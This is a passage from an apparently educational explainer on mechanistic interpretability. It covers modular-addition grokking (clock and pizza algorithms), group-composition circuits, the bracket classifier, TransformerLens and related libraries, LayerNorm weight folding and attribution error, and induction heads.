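| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The next-highest scores are for 53 and 21, 16 steps either side of 37, and they are 2.41 lower than the score for 37. The table weights every frequency equally, while the trained network weights them somewhat differently. The table also shows only that the formula works, and most of the exercise is about whether the network uses it.

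### What each piece of evidence shows

Students start by running all 12,769 sums through the network. They then arrange one neuron's activations in a square grid, with x along one side and y along the other. Balcells (2024) found this step the hardest to grasp, according to *Grokking Modular Addition*, a learner's write-up of the exercise. The grid shows a repeating pattern, and so do the attention weights.

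A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, shows that the embedding has substantial weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. This is good evidence that the network represents numbers as waves, but it doesn't show how the network combines those waves or whether it uses all of them. One of the six frequencies plays no significant part in the later layers.

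For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing waves of a single frequency and their products explains more than 85% of the variation in activation. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five remaining frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(x + y)) and sin(w(x + y)) explain 93 to 98% of the variation in the activations. These results show where the angle of the sum, w(x + y), appears in the network, but they are correlations, and the network might compute its answers from whatever the formulas leave out.

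Nanda and colleagues therefore intervened:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the neurons' cos(w(x + y)) and sin(w(x + y)) terms | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten output directions | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions leaves the network worse than chance. Discarding everything except the proposed calculation improves its performance. This is strong evidence that the network depends on these waves. The fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks because the rest of the network still runs in full before anyone filters the logits, as arena-in-12-weeks points out. The course page also recommends keeping an equal number of randomly chosen frequencies as a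 control. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) includes such a control in its study of modular addition, averaging over 20 random draws for each network.

### Watching the algorithm form

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses barely change, so the network appears to have stopped learning. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished network to define two *progress measures*, quantities that track a mechanism while it forms. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. A network that relies on memorized answers has a low excluded loss because it doesn't need the key frequencies.

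| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | memorization | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | circuit formation | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | cleanup | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The general method therefore forms gradually, well before the test loss drops. The sudden improvement comes when weight decay removes the memorized answers, which had been interfering. Nanda and colleagues had to analyze the finished network to know which frequencies to track with either measure. They could not use the measures to predict when grokking would happen, and mechanisms in language models need different measures.

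The five frequencies are largely accidental. Four more networks with different random starting weights used three or four frequencies each, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31, or 40, 44 and 53. He et al. explain that each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies, which compete during training until one dominates. That frequency is the one that starts out strong and with its input and output waves well aligned. A single neuron's output is noisy, but neurons of the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs.

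### Clocks and pizzas

If the frequencies are accidental, the algorithm might be too. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention that weighted both numbers equally, so it could not use attention to multiply. Both reached perfect accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm above the *clock*, because it adds angles the way a clock adds hours. They found that the fixed-attention network used another method, the *pizza*, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half their sum. In general, the midpoint is

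cos(w(x − y)/2) × (cos(w(x + y)/2), sin(w(x + y)/2))

so the network only has to double the angle w(x + y)/2. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values. The resulting score for z is about

|cos(w(x − y)/2)| × cos(w(x + y − z))

The extra factor at the front makes it possible to tell the two methods apart. When the two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. A pizza network's output should therefore be less certain when the two numbers lie far apart on a circle, and the network needs several circles so that numbers far apart on one are closer together on another.

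The fixed-attention network behaved this way. With only one of its circles left, it was 32.8% accurate, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between x and y. With three circles, it was 91.4% accurate, while the ordinary network was 100% accurate. Zhong and colleagues also measured how little the correct answer's logit depended on the difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. As they gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks changed from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. Some networks seemed to use a mixture of the two algorithms.

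Students could easily miss this difference if they relied on formula fits alone. *Grokking Can Be Steered* fitted the clock's waves to artificial logits built from the pizza formula, and the waves still explained 81% of the variation. The study's own networks had clearly clock-like outputs, scoring between 0.976 and 0.990 on the difference measure, and adding the pizza formula barely improved the fit.

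Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description well. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12% of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or looping curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. A network that fails the test may still use a related algorithm, since waves of different frequencies can also trace looping curves.

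Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between clock and pizza networks. They took one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to neurons of the same frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed a flat disc, the shape that midpoints produce, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They then trained 703 networks of each kind and found the two kinds almost indistinguishable in this respect. They conclude that the pure clock does not arise naturally in these architectures.

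This result weakens the claim that the two networks work in entirely different ways, but the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured remains. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly compare the inputs to the neurons, while the scores of 0.17 and 0.85 describe the network's output. Two networks can start from the same disc and still differ in how well they correct for distance.

### The dispute over permutations

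Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of objects with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all such tasks. The network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. To score an answer z, the network multiplies this combined matrix by the matrix of z's inverse and adds up the diagonal of the result. The sum is largest when z is right. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(x + y − z)), so the clock is a special case of this algorithm.

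Chughtai and colleagues found evidence similar to that of Nanda and colleagues. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits of a network trained on rearrangements of five objects. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other uses 4 × 4 matrices, and removing the products of these from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks trained from 50 random starts often learned different families. Chughtai and colleagues therefore found evidence only for *weak universality*, in which similar networks follow the same principles in different ways, and not for *strong universality*, in which they learn the same circuits.

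*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same set-up for five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. Almost every neuron's input takes only a few distinct values. One neuron might respond only to where a particular object is, and its two inputs cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement puts a certain object in a certain position. Five objects give 25 pairs of object and position, and such neurons can together identify any rearrangement without multiplying matrices. Other neurons detect whether the combined rearrangement is even or odd.

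How could both analyses look convincing? The facts about which object is in which position span the same space as the 4 × 4 matrices plus a constant. Removing that space from the network therefore damages it under either explanation, so Chughtai and colleagues' ablations cannot decide between them. The coset account has the advantage of explaining why the inputs take so few values, which matrix multiplication alone does not. Stander and colleagues drew a sobering lesson from the disagreement, that it is very hard to be confident of an interpretation even for so simple and well understood a task. (Networks whose mechanism is known in advance allow a more direct check.)

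### A proposed common algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these solutions use the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder and form a set called a *coset*. The answer is 10, the only number in both cosets.

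The theorem does not apply directly to 113, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. A neuron is active on such a set, and the network finds the answer where the sets for different frequencies overlap. This also explains why a few frequencies are enough, and they prove that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For 113, their formula implies that with four frequencies chosen at random, the right answer scores highest at least half the time.

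McCracken and colleagues tested transformers and plain MLP networks of one to four layers, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn frequencies that match those cosets. One exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns every available frequency. They don't know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a few.

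McCracken and colleagues unify clocks and pizzas by leaving out detail, comparing them to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. That is a reasonable way to define an algorithm, and by that definition these networks may well share one. But a student who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs the detail, because a pizza with one circle fails on distant pairs and a clock does not.

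The Fourier description also fits some other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same products of waves in a network that receives two numbers as images and generates an image of their sum. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds that each neuron settles on a single frequency in a generalized version of the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that not every modular operation has an exact algorithm to look for, so it tracks training with two summary measures. One, suited to addition, is how few frequencies dominate. The other, suited to multiplication, is how far the waves lean towards either cosines or sines.

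### Addition in language models

Waves also appear when language models compute ordinary sums such as 36 + 59 = 95, which don't wrap around. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou et al., 2024) studied a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition. Low-frequency waves, handled mainly by the MLP layers, gave the approximate size of the answer. High-frequency waves, handled mainly by attention, determined properties such as whether the answer was even or odd. Models trained on addition from scratch lacked the high-frequency part and were less accurate.

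Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models with six to eight billion weights represent a number as a helix. The position along the helix gives the number's size, and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 give its remainders. They argue that the models add by a version of the clock, but they did not establish exactly how the components combine the helices of the two numbers.

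Two other studies describe less uniform methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic to a small set of neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as responding when the result falls in a certain range or has a certain remainder. They call this combination a "bag of heuristics". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found parallel paths. One estimated the sum, another computed the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

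These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but it could also be responding to a position on a circle with a period of 10. The toy network contributes the idea of looking for remainders on circles. It doesn't estimate size, because size means little when numbers wrap around. Nothing in its training data would have led it to learn several overlapping rules for ordinary numbers.

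### The balanced bracket classifier

ARENA's other exercise on a learned algorithm uses a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A person can check this from left to right by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. The total must never fall below zero and must end at zero. The string "(()" fails because it ends at 1. The string "())(" ends at zero but fails because the total drops to −1 before that.

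The transformer processes the whole string at once, so it doesn't need to keep a running total. One attention head in the first layer attends roughly evenly to the brackets and writes opposite vectors for opening and closing brackets, which add up to a tally. MLP neurons turn the tally into a signal that distinguishes zero from other values, and a head in the last layer copies this signal to the position where the model's answer is read. Another head in the last layer mainly handles strings whose running total becomes invalid partway through, although the two heads' roles overlap.

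Students find these heads by direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component's output pushes the answer towards "unbalanced". In a plot of 3,604 strings, the two kinds of failure vary mainly along different heads' axes. Like the Fourier spectra, this evidence is correlational, and attribution can miss a head that acts through later layers. According to the course page, the case for the tally is stronger than that for the other branch. The page recommends patching the first-layer head to check whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right.

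## How software libraries present a transformer to students

To patch an attention head in the bracket classifier, a student has to change an activation while the model is running, and ordinary model code has no convenient place to do this. ARENA's interpretability exercises therefore rely mostly on TransformerLens, a Python library that Neel Nanda created in 2022. He writes on its project page that after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, he found excellent tools for training and using language models but very few for examining them. Any such library also divides the model into named parts, which makes some things easier to notice than others.

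### Hooks, caches and separate heads

TransformerLens attaches a *hook point* to each activation, a named place where a student's own function can read or replace the value while the model runs. The command `run_with_cache` runs the model and returns a *cache* of all the activations, stored by name. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* does this with GPT-2 small and a text of 33 tokens, so the cache entry for the attention weights in layer 0 is a 12 × 33 × 33 array, with one 33 × 33 grid for each of the 12 heads.

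The library also splits the weights by head. GPT-2's original code computes the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads with one 768 × 2,304 matrix. TransformerLens instead stores 12 query matrices, each 768 × 64, and does the same for keys and values. The model's output is identical, because joining the heads' outputs and multiplying them by one large matrix is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the results.

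With the heads on a separate axis, ablating one takes a few lines:

```python
def remove_head(value, hook):
    value[:, :, 8, :] = 0      # prompt, position, head, coordinate
    return value

loss = model.run_with_hooks(tokens, return_type="loss",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_v", remove_head)])
```

The function sets the head's value vectors to zero, so the head moves no information between positions. In the notebook, this raises the loss from 3.999 to 5.453, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 4.3.

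The notebook's text describes this as removing head 7, but its code removes head 8. Both heads exist, so Python reports no error. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) make a similar slip in their paper on another library, *pyvene*. They label position 3 of "The capital of Spain is" as the third token, but counting starts at zero, so position 3 is "Spain", the fourth token. Students can catch such mistakes by printing the name of whatever they are about to change.

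### How the older version rewrites the weights

Until 2026, the standard way to load a model in TransformerLens was a class called HookedTransformer. It contains its own implementation of the transformer and, by default, changes the weights while loading them. The reason is *LayerNorm*, the rescaling step through which every layer of GPT-2 reads the residual stream. For a stream vector x, LayerNorm computes

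n(x) = (x − mean(x)) / σ(x)

LN(x) = n(x) ⊙ w + b

The mean and the standard deviation σ run over the vector's 768 coordinates, w and b are a learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A matrix W and a bias B always follow, so the scale and shift can move into them:

LN(x)W + B = n(x)W′ + B′, where W′ = diag(w)W and B′ = B + bW

In a two-dimensional example, folding LayerNorm's scale w and bias b into the next weight matrix W leaves the output unchanged. Let the normalized input be n(x) = (1, −1), with w = (2, 0.5) and b = (0, 1), and let W be a single column (3, 4) with no bias. LayerNorm gives (2, 0.5), and multiplying by W gives 6 + 2 = 8. After folding, the column is (6, 2) and the bias is 4, so the output is 6 − 2 + 4 = 8.

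HookedTransformer also centres the weights that write to the stream, so that every vector a component adds has a mean of zero. This shifts every coordinate of the stream by the same amount. Each later component that reads the stream first subtracts the mean, and σ measures spread around the mean, so the shift doesn't affect what the component computes. It can affect the results in models such as Llama, which use a simpler step called RMSNorm that doesn't subtract the mean. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should turn centring off when they fold RMSNorm.

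Centring the unembedding subtracts the average token's column from every column. At each position, all the logits then fall by the same amount k, which softmax cancels:

e^(lᵢ − k) / Σⱼ e^(lⱼ − k) = e^(lᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(lⱼ)

Individual logits change, but probabilities and logit differences don't.

HookedTransformer's last default step is to move the constant bias that each head adds to its value vectors into the layer's output bias. Attention weights sum to one, so this bias contributes the same vector at every position, whatever the head attends to.

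GPT-2's unembedding has no bias, but folding the final LayerNorm's shift into it creates one, with a value for each token. These values roughly follow how common a token is, at 6.98 for "the" and about −3.8 for the rarest tokens. The value is 2.90 for "John" and 1.60 for "Mary", which makes "John" 3.7 times as likely with everything else equal. A student who tests the indirect object task only on sentences that end in "John" would therefore attribute 1.30 too much of the logit difference to the model's use of the prompt.

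Folding LayerNorm into the model's weights can conflict with other tools. The tutorial for Tuned Lens, which reads predictions from intermediate layers, turns folding off because Tuned Lens applies the final LayerNorm itself.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution, which students use on the bracket classifier, works because the final stream r is a sum of component outputs. Let cᵢ be the output of component i, and let d be the unembedding column for one token minus the column for the other. With the rewritten weights,

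logit difference = r·d / σ(r) + constant = Σᵢ cᵢ·d / σ(r) + constant

The constant is the difference between the two tokens' biases. Each component's share is cᵢ·d / σ(r), and the shares add up exactly.

The shares are only approximate, however, as an answer to the question students usually care about, which is how much the logit difference would change if a component's output were missing from the final stream. Removing c also changes the standard deviation, so the true *direct effect* is

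r·d / σ(r) − (r − c)·d / σ(r − c)

Suppose r·d is 40, c·d is 10 and σ(r) is 10. The logit difference is 40 / 10 = 4, and the component's attributed share is 10 / 10 = 1. If removing the component lowers the standard deviation to 8, the logit difference becomes 30 / 8 = 3.75, so the direct effect is only 0.25.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error by comparing the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect. The library's own explanation of its weight rewriting, *further comments*, however, suggests that users can mostly treat the scale as a constant, except when a circuit makes up a good part of the stream's length.

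The 49% figure may not apply to logit differences, which Baroni and colleagues did not test. Subtracting the two formulas shows why. The error is

(r − c)·d × (1/σ(r − c) − 1/σ(r))

so it is small if the rest of the stream barely distinguishes the two tokens, however much the scale changes.

Baroni and colleagues also removed the source of the error by replacing LayerNorm's division by σ with division by a fixed number, one place at a time, and fine-tuning the model between replacements. GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.01 after the same fine-tuning with LayerNorm left in. Direct logit attribution is exact in the new model.

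The new models are overconfident, though, which suggests that LayerNorm is useful. GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer that affect all logits about equally. Replacing the output of any of the three strongest with its average raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. These neurons work by changing σ. Attribution by logit difference would show them contributing almost nothing, so a student who trusted it would conclude that they do nothing.

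Attribution misses effects that pass through later layers. Students trace these effects with path patching, which they learn in the exercise on the indirect object task.

### TransformerLens 3.0 and old notebooks

TransformerLens 3.0 appeared on 17 April 2026. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes adding new models as the biggest difficulty with earlier versions, because someone had to fit each new architecture into the library's single implementation. Any mismatch with the original was a possible bug. The recommended replacement, TransformerBridge, runs the original code from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, and uses an adapter for each architecture to attach the familiar hook points. TransformerBridge launched with 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

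TransformerBridge keeps the original weights by default. A student who wants the old rewriting calls `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. The algebra above shows which results depend on this choice:

| Quantity | With original instead of rewritten weights |
|---|---|
| Probabilities and loss | same |
| Logit differences | same |
| A single logit | shifted, equally for all tokens at a position |
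| Attention patterns | same |
| MLP neuron activations | same |
| Residual stream | different mean |
| A head's value vectors | include the constant bias |
| Loss after patching a head from another prompt | same |
| Loss after setting a head's values to zero | usually different |

The last row matters for the ablation example. Setting the value vectors to zero also removes the constant bias if it is still inside the head, but not if HookedTransformer has moved it to the layer. Patching isn't affected, because both prompts have the same constant.

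Existing course notebooks don't have to change yet because HookedTransformer still works throughout version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. If someone updates only the line that loads the model, the notebook will usually run without errors and its predictions will match the old ones, but some of its ablation results and attribution plots may not. The TransformerLens migration guide recommends compatibility mode for analyses that depend on the old weights.

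TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the same new hook name, `attn.hook_out`, for both the attention layer's output and the residual stream after that output has been added to it. It also lists one new name for LayerNorm's scale and its normalized output, which used to have separate names. The old names still work as aliases. The fault may lie in the code or only in the documentation, so a teacher should compare the actual values before replacing the old names.

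### NNsight and pyvene

NNsight also runs the original model, but it exposes the original names and layout as well. Students write ordinary PyTorch statements inside a tracing block, and NNsight inserts them into the model's run. (PyTorch is the software in which most of these models exist.) Removing the same head from GPT-2 small would look like this:

```python
with model.trace(text):
    model.transformer.h[0].attn.c_proj.input[:, :, 512:576] = 0
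    output = model.output.save()
```

The student has to know that the code joins the heads' 64-number outputs end to end, so head 8 occupies coordinates 512 to 575. Using these coordinates is less convenient than writing `8`, but it shows how the real model stores its heads.

An example in *NNsight and NDIF* sets three neurons in Llama 3.1-8B to 10, which changes the model's continuation of "The truth is the" from "truth" to "lie". Adding `remote=True` runs the same code on the shared NDIF service. The paper's speed tests, which predate TransformerBridge, give little reason to prefer either NNsight or TransformerLens for small experiments. Loading Llama 3.1-8B took 6 seconds with NNsight and 21 with TransformerLens, probably because TransformerLens rewrites the weights, but patching took about a third of a second with either.

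Experiments that access a model's original code directly can break when that code changes. In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) describes how version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library changed Llama and Qwen layers to return their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, a kind of list. Code that took the first item of the tuple then got the activations for the first prompt in the batch, which caused bugs in many interpretability experiments without producing an error message. Dumas's library, nnterp, gives NNsight models uniform names and runs automatic checks when a model loads, such as whether attention weights sum to one. These checks caught the change on the first day.

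In pyvene, a library by Wu and colleagues, a student describes an intervention in a short configuration that specifies the layer, the component and the type of change. Other people can download the configuration along with the model. The library also supports recurrent networks, which call the same component once per time step. An ordinary hook would fire at every step, so pyvene counts the calls and intervenes only at the chosen one.

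Interventions in pyvene can also have trainable parts, which makes it easy to compare them with probes. Wu and colleagues used sentences such as "Sarah walked because she" to look for gender in Pythia-6.9B. A probe read the right pronoun from almost every layer and position with 100% accuracy. They then trained an intervention to find a single direction that would switch the pronoun when swapped between sentences. The intervention succeeded at far fewer layers and positions, so the model probably didn't use most of what the probe found.

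| Library | Model code | How students specify a change |
|---|---|---|
| HookedTransformer | its own version | a function at a named hook point |
| TransformerBridge | original | a function at a named hook point |
| NNsight | original | PyTorch statements in a tracing block |
| nnterp | original | as in NNsight, with uniform names |
| pyvene | original | a configuration |

### What each view makes easy to miss

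The papers and manuals for these libraries document speed, coverage and numerical errors. They do not measure what students learn, so any claim about the libraries' effect on students is an inference from their design.

Splitting the weights by head probably encourages students to treat each head as a unit with one job, but a mechanism can be spread over several heads, and one head can take part in several mechanisms. The separate query and key matrices are also less meaningful than they look, because only their product affects the attention scores, and many different pairs produce the same scores. TransformerLens has an experimental option, off by default, that replaces each pair with an equivalent one that might be easier to interpret.

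Students will probably also neglect MLPs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough to show on a 12 × 12 grid, but it has 36,864 MLP neurons. Students can easily access the neurons, since the cache stores their activations and can split the residual stream into individual neurons' contributions. However, the worked example of direct logit attribution in TransformerLens' *transformer lens.ActivationCache* uses a setting, `mode="attn"`, that leaves out MLP layers. The example is meant to show which component makes a tiny model continue "Why did the chicken cross the" with "road". The answer is an attention layer, but the setting had already ruled out the MLPs.

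Newer architectures match GPT-2's layout less closely. In Llama 3.1-8B, each layer has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists an option that shows the shared keys and values as if every head had its own. This keeps old head-by-head code working, but it also lets a student change the keys for one head without changing them for the other three, which no change to the model's key weights could do.

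Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When two experts score almost equally, a tiny rounding error can change which one the router picks. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests on the Mixtral model, the size of the error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends leaving the weights unchanged, because even a mathematically exact rewriting changes the rounding. The layer's combined output also doesn't show which experts the router chose, and as of November 2025 nnterp did not offer standard access to the router's scores.

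Original code can also hide the grid of attention weights that introductory lessons display, because fast attention software often doesn't store it. To see the grid in nnterp, a student has to switch to a slower implementation, and some architectures don't have this option. TransformerBridge can also load Mamba models, which have no attention heads in the usual sense, but its standard test suite leaves them out because the tests were written for models with the parts of a transformer.

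## Induction heads

In ARENA's introductory exercises, students use TransformerLens to find a circuit called the *induction head*, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head at the second A attends to the B that followed the first A and raises B's score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by both behaviors, which it calls prefix matching and copying. It measures them on repeated random tokens, so that familiar phrases cannot produce the result.

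The rule works for any A and B, but it makes predictable mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that a model got worse at predicting this "Potter" while induction heads were forming during training.

### How two heads work together

At a new "Mrs", the obvious match is an earlier "Mrs", but the useful token is the one after it. An earlier head solves this problem by labelling each position with the token before it. The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into pieces, so the stream looks roughly like this (the labels are really directions, not words):

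| Token | Label from the earlier head |
|---|---|
| Mrs | (start of text) |
| D | "after Mrs" |
| urs | "after D" |
| ley | "after urs" |

The circuit then has three steps:

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's label into the residual stream.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "Mrs" compares its query, "Mrs", with these labels. The best match is "after Mrs", at the position of "D".
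3. The induction head copies "D" from that position, which raises the logit of "D".

Elhage and colleagues call this *K-composition* because the second head builds its keys from the first head's output. In Q-composition and V-composition, the later head uses an earlier head's output to build its queries or values, respectively. The circuit needs two layers because heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can use the other's output.

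Heads can also produce the same behaviour through Q-composition, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2. The earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and copies its position. The later head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. ARENA's two-layer model adds position information only to queries and keys, so its heads cannot copy a position directly. *Induction heads*, an illustrated explainer, notes that transformers seem able to work out positions again by themselves, but its author knew of no evidence that they build induction heads this way.

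### The QK and OV circuits

A head has four weight matrices, but they act only as two products. For a current position i and an earlier position j:

attention score = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K

vector copied = W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

(Models also divide the score by a constant.) The first product is the head's *QK circuit*, which determines where it attends, and the second is its *OV circuit*, which determines what it copies. Multiplying each by the embedding or unembedding matrices gives a table that a person can read directly, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

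Elhage and colleagues found that the separation between the QK and OV circuits causes errors in one-layer models. In "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", the QK circuit depends only on "keep" and the current word, "in" or "at", while the OV circuit depends only on "keep" and the next word. Because neither circuit depends on all three words, a head that makes both phrases more likely must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

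### The classroom test

ARENA's model has two layers, each with 12 attention heads, and no MLPs. Students give it a block of random tokens followed by the same block. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary of 50,278, the lowest possible average loss on the first copy is ln 50,278, or about 10.8. The loss falls sharply on the second copy, so the model must be using the first, but the loss doesn't show how.

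The next step is to compute an *induction score* for each head. Let A[i, j] be the attention weight from position i to position j:

score = (1/N) Σ A[i, i − (N − 1)], summed over the positions i of the second copy

In A B C A B C, numbered from zero, an induction head at the second A (position 3) should attend to the first B (position 1), which is N − 1 = 2 positions back, where N is the length of the repeated sequence. Counting back N positions instead finds heads that attend to the earlier copy of the same token. A head that always attends to the right position scores 1. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, heads 1.4 and 1.10 usually score highly in this model, while 0.7 is a previous-token head. Shuffling the second copy should make the scores drop, so it is a good control.

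Students then ablate a high-scoring head. arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box* recommends comparing the loss on the second copy with the model intact, without the candidate head, and without a head that has a low induction score. Removing the candidate should raise the loss much more than removing the low-scoring head. If the model has two strong induction heads, one may partly compensate for the other's removal, so students should also try removing both.

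The last step checks the weights. To measure K-composition, Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices of the two heads and compute

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV belongs to the earlier one, and the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value expected for random matrices is then subtracted. A high result means that the later head reads what the earlier head writes, but it does not show that the later head matches equal tokens.

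Elhage and colleagues test for induction heads by examining the eigenvalues of the OV and QK circuits. Positive eigenvalues in the OV circuit roughly mean that tokens raise their own scores, as copying requires. In the QK circuit, they roughly mean that the head attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. All the induction heads in their two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both circuits. This is good evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores. Elhage and colleagues also corrected their diagram of the composition measures because of a software bug, so it is worth checking the circuit another way.

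In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a test of how well simple rules capture what these heads do. Redwood replaced heads' attention in similar two-layer models with idealized patterns and measured how much of the damage from ablation this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, avoided only about 65%, so the textbook algorithm describes most but not all of what that head does. Matching two preceding tokens as well as one avoided another 10%.

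The test needs adjusting for some larger models. According to a tutorial for Penzai, another interpretability library, uniformly random tokens tend to confuse Google's Gemma, which was trained on natural text. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens instead. Its control ablations exclude the 300 heads with the highest induction scores, to avoid picking weaker induction heads as random controls.

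### What a high induction score establishes

A high induction score shows that a head has the right attention pattern on repeated random tokens, but not that it copies the tokens it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right token and then lower that token's logit. The pattern can also depend on the text. arena-in-12-weeks notes that head 1.4 can attend mainly to the first token on ordinary prose.

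Induction behaviour does not prove that a model uses K-composition, since GPT-2 may produce the behaviour by Q-composition. Even a full account of the mechanism does not show how much of the model's wider ability that mechanism explains.

In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the highest induction score in each of eight small open models was between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head, so the pattern is easy to find. But the head is only part of the mechanism behind copying. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, removing the top head reduced a score for copying repeated text by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. Models with higher induction scores tended to gain more from context, but with only eight models the correlation was not statistically significant.

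### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

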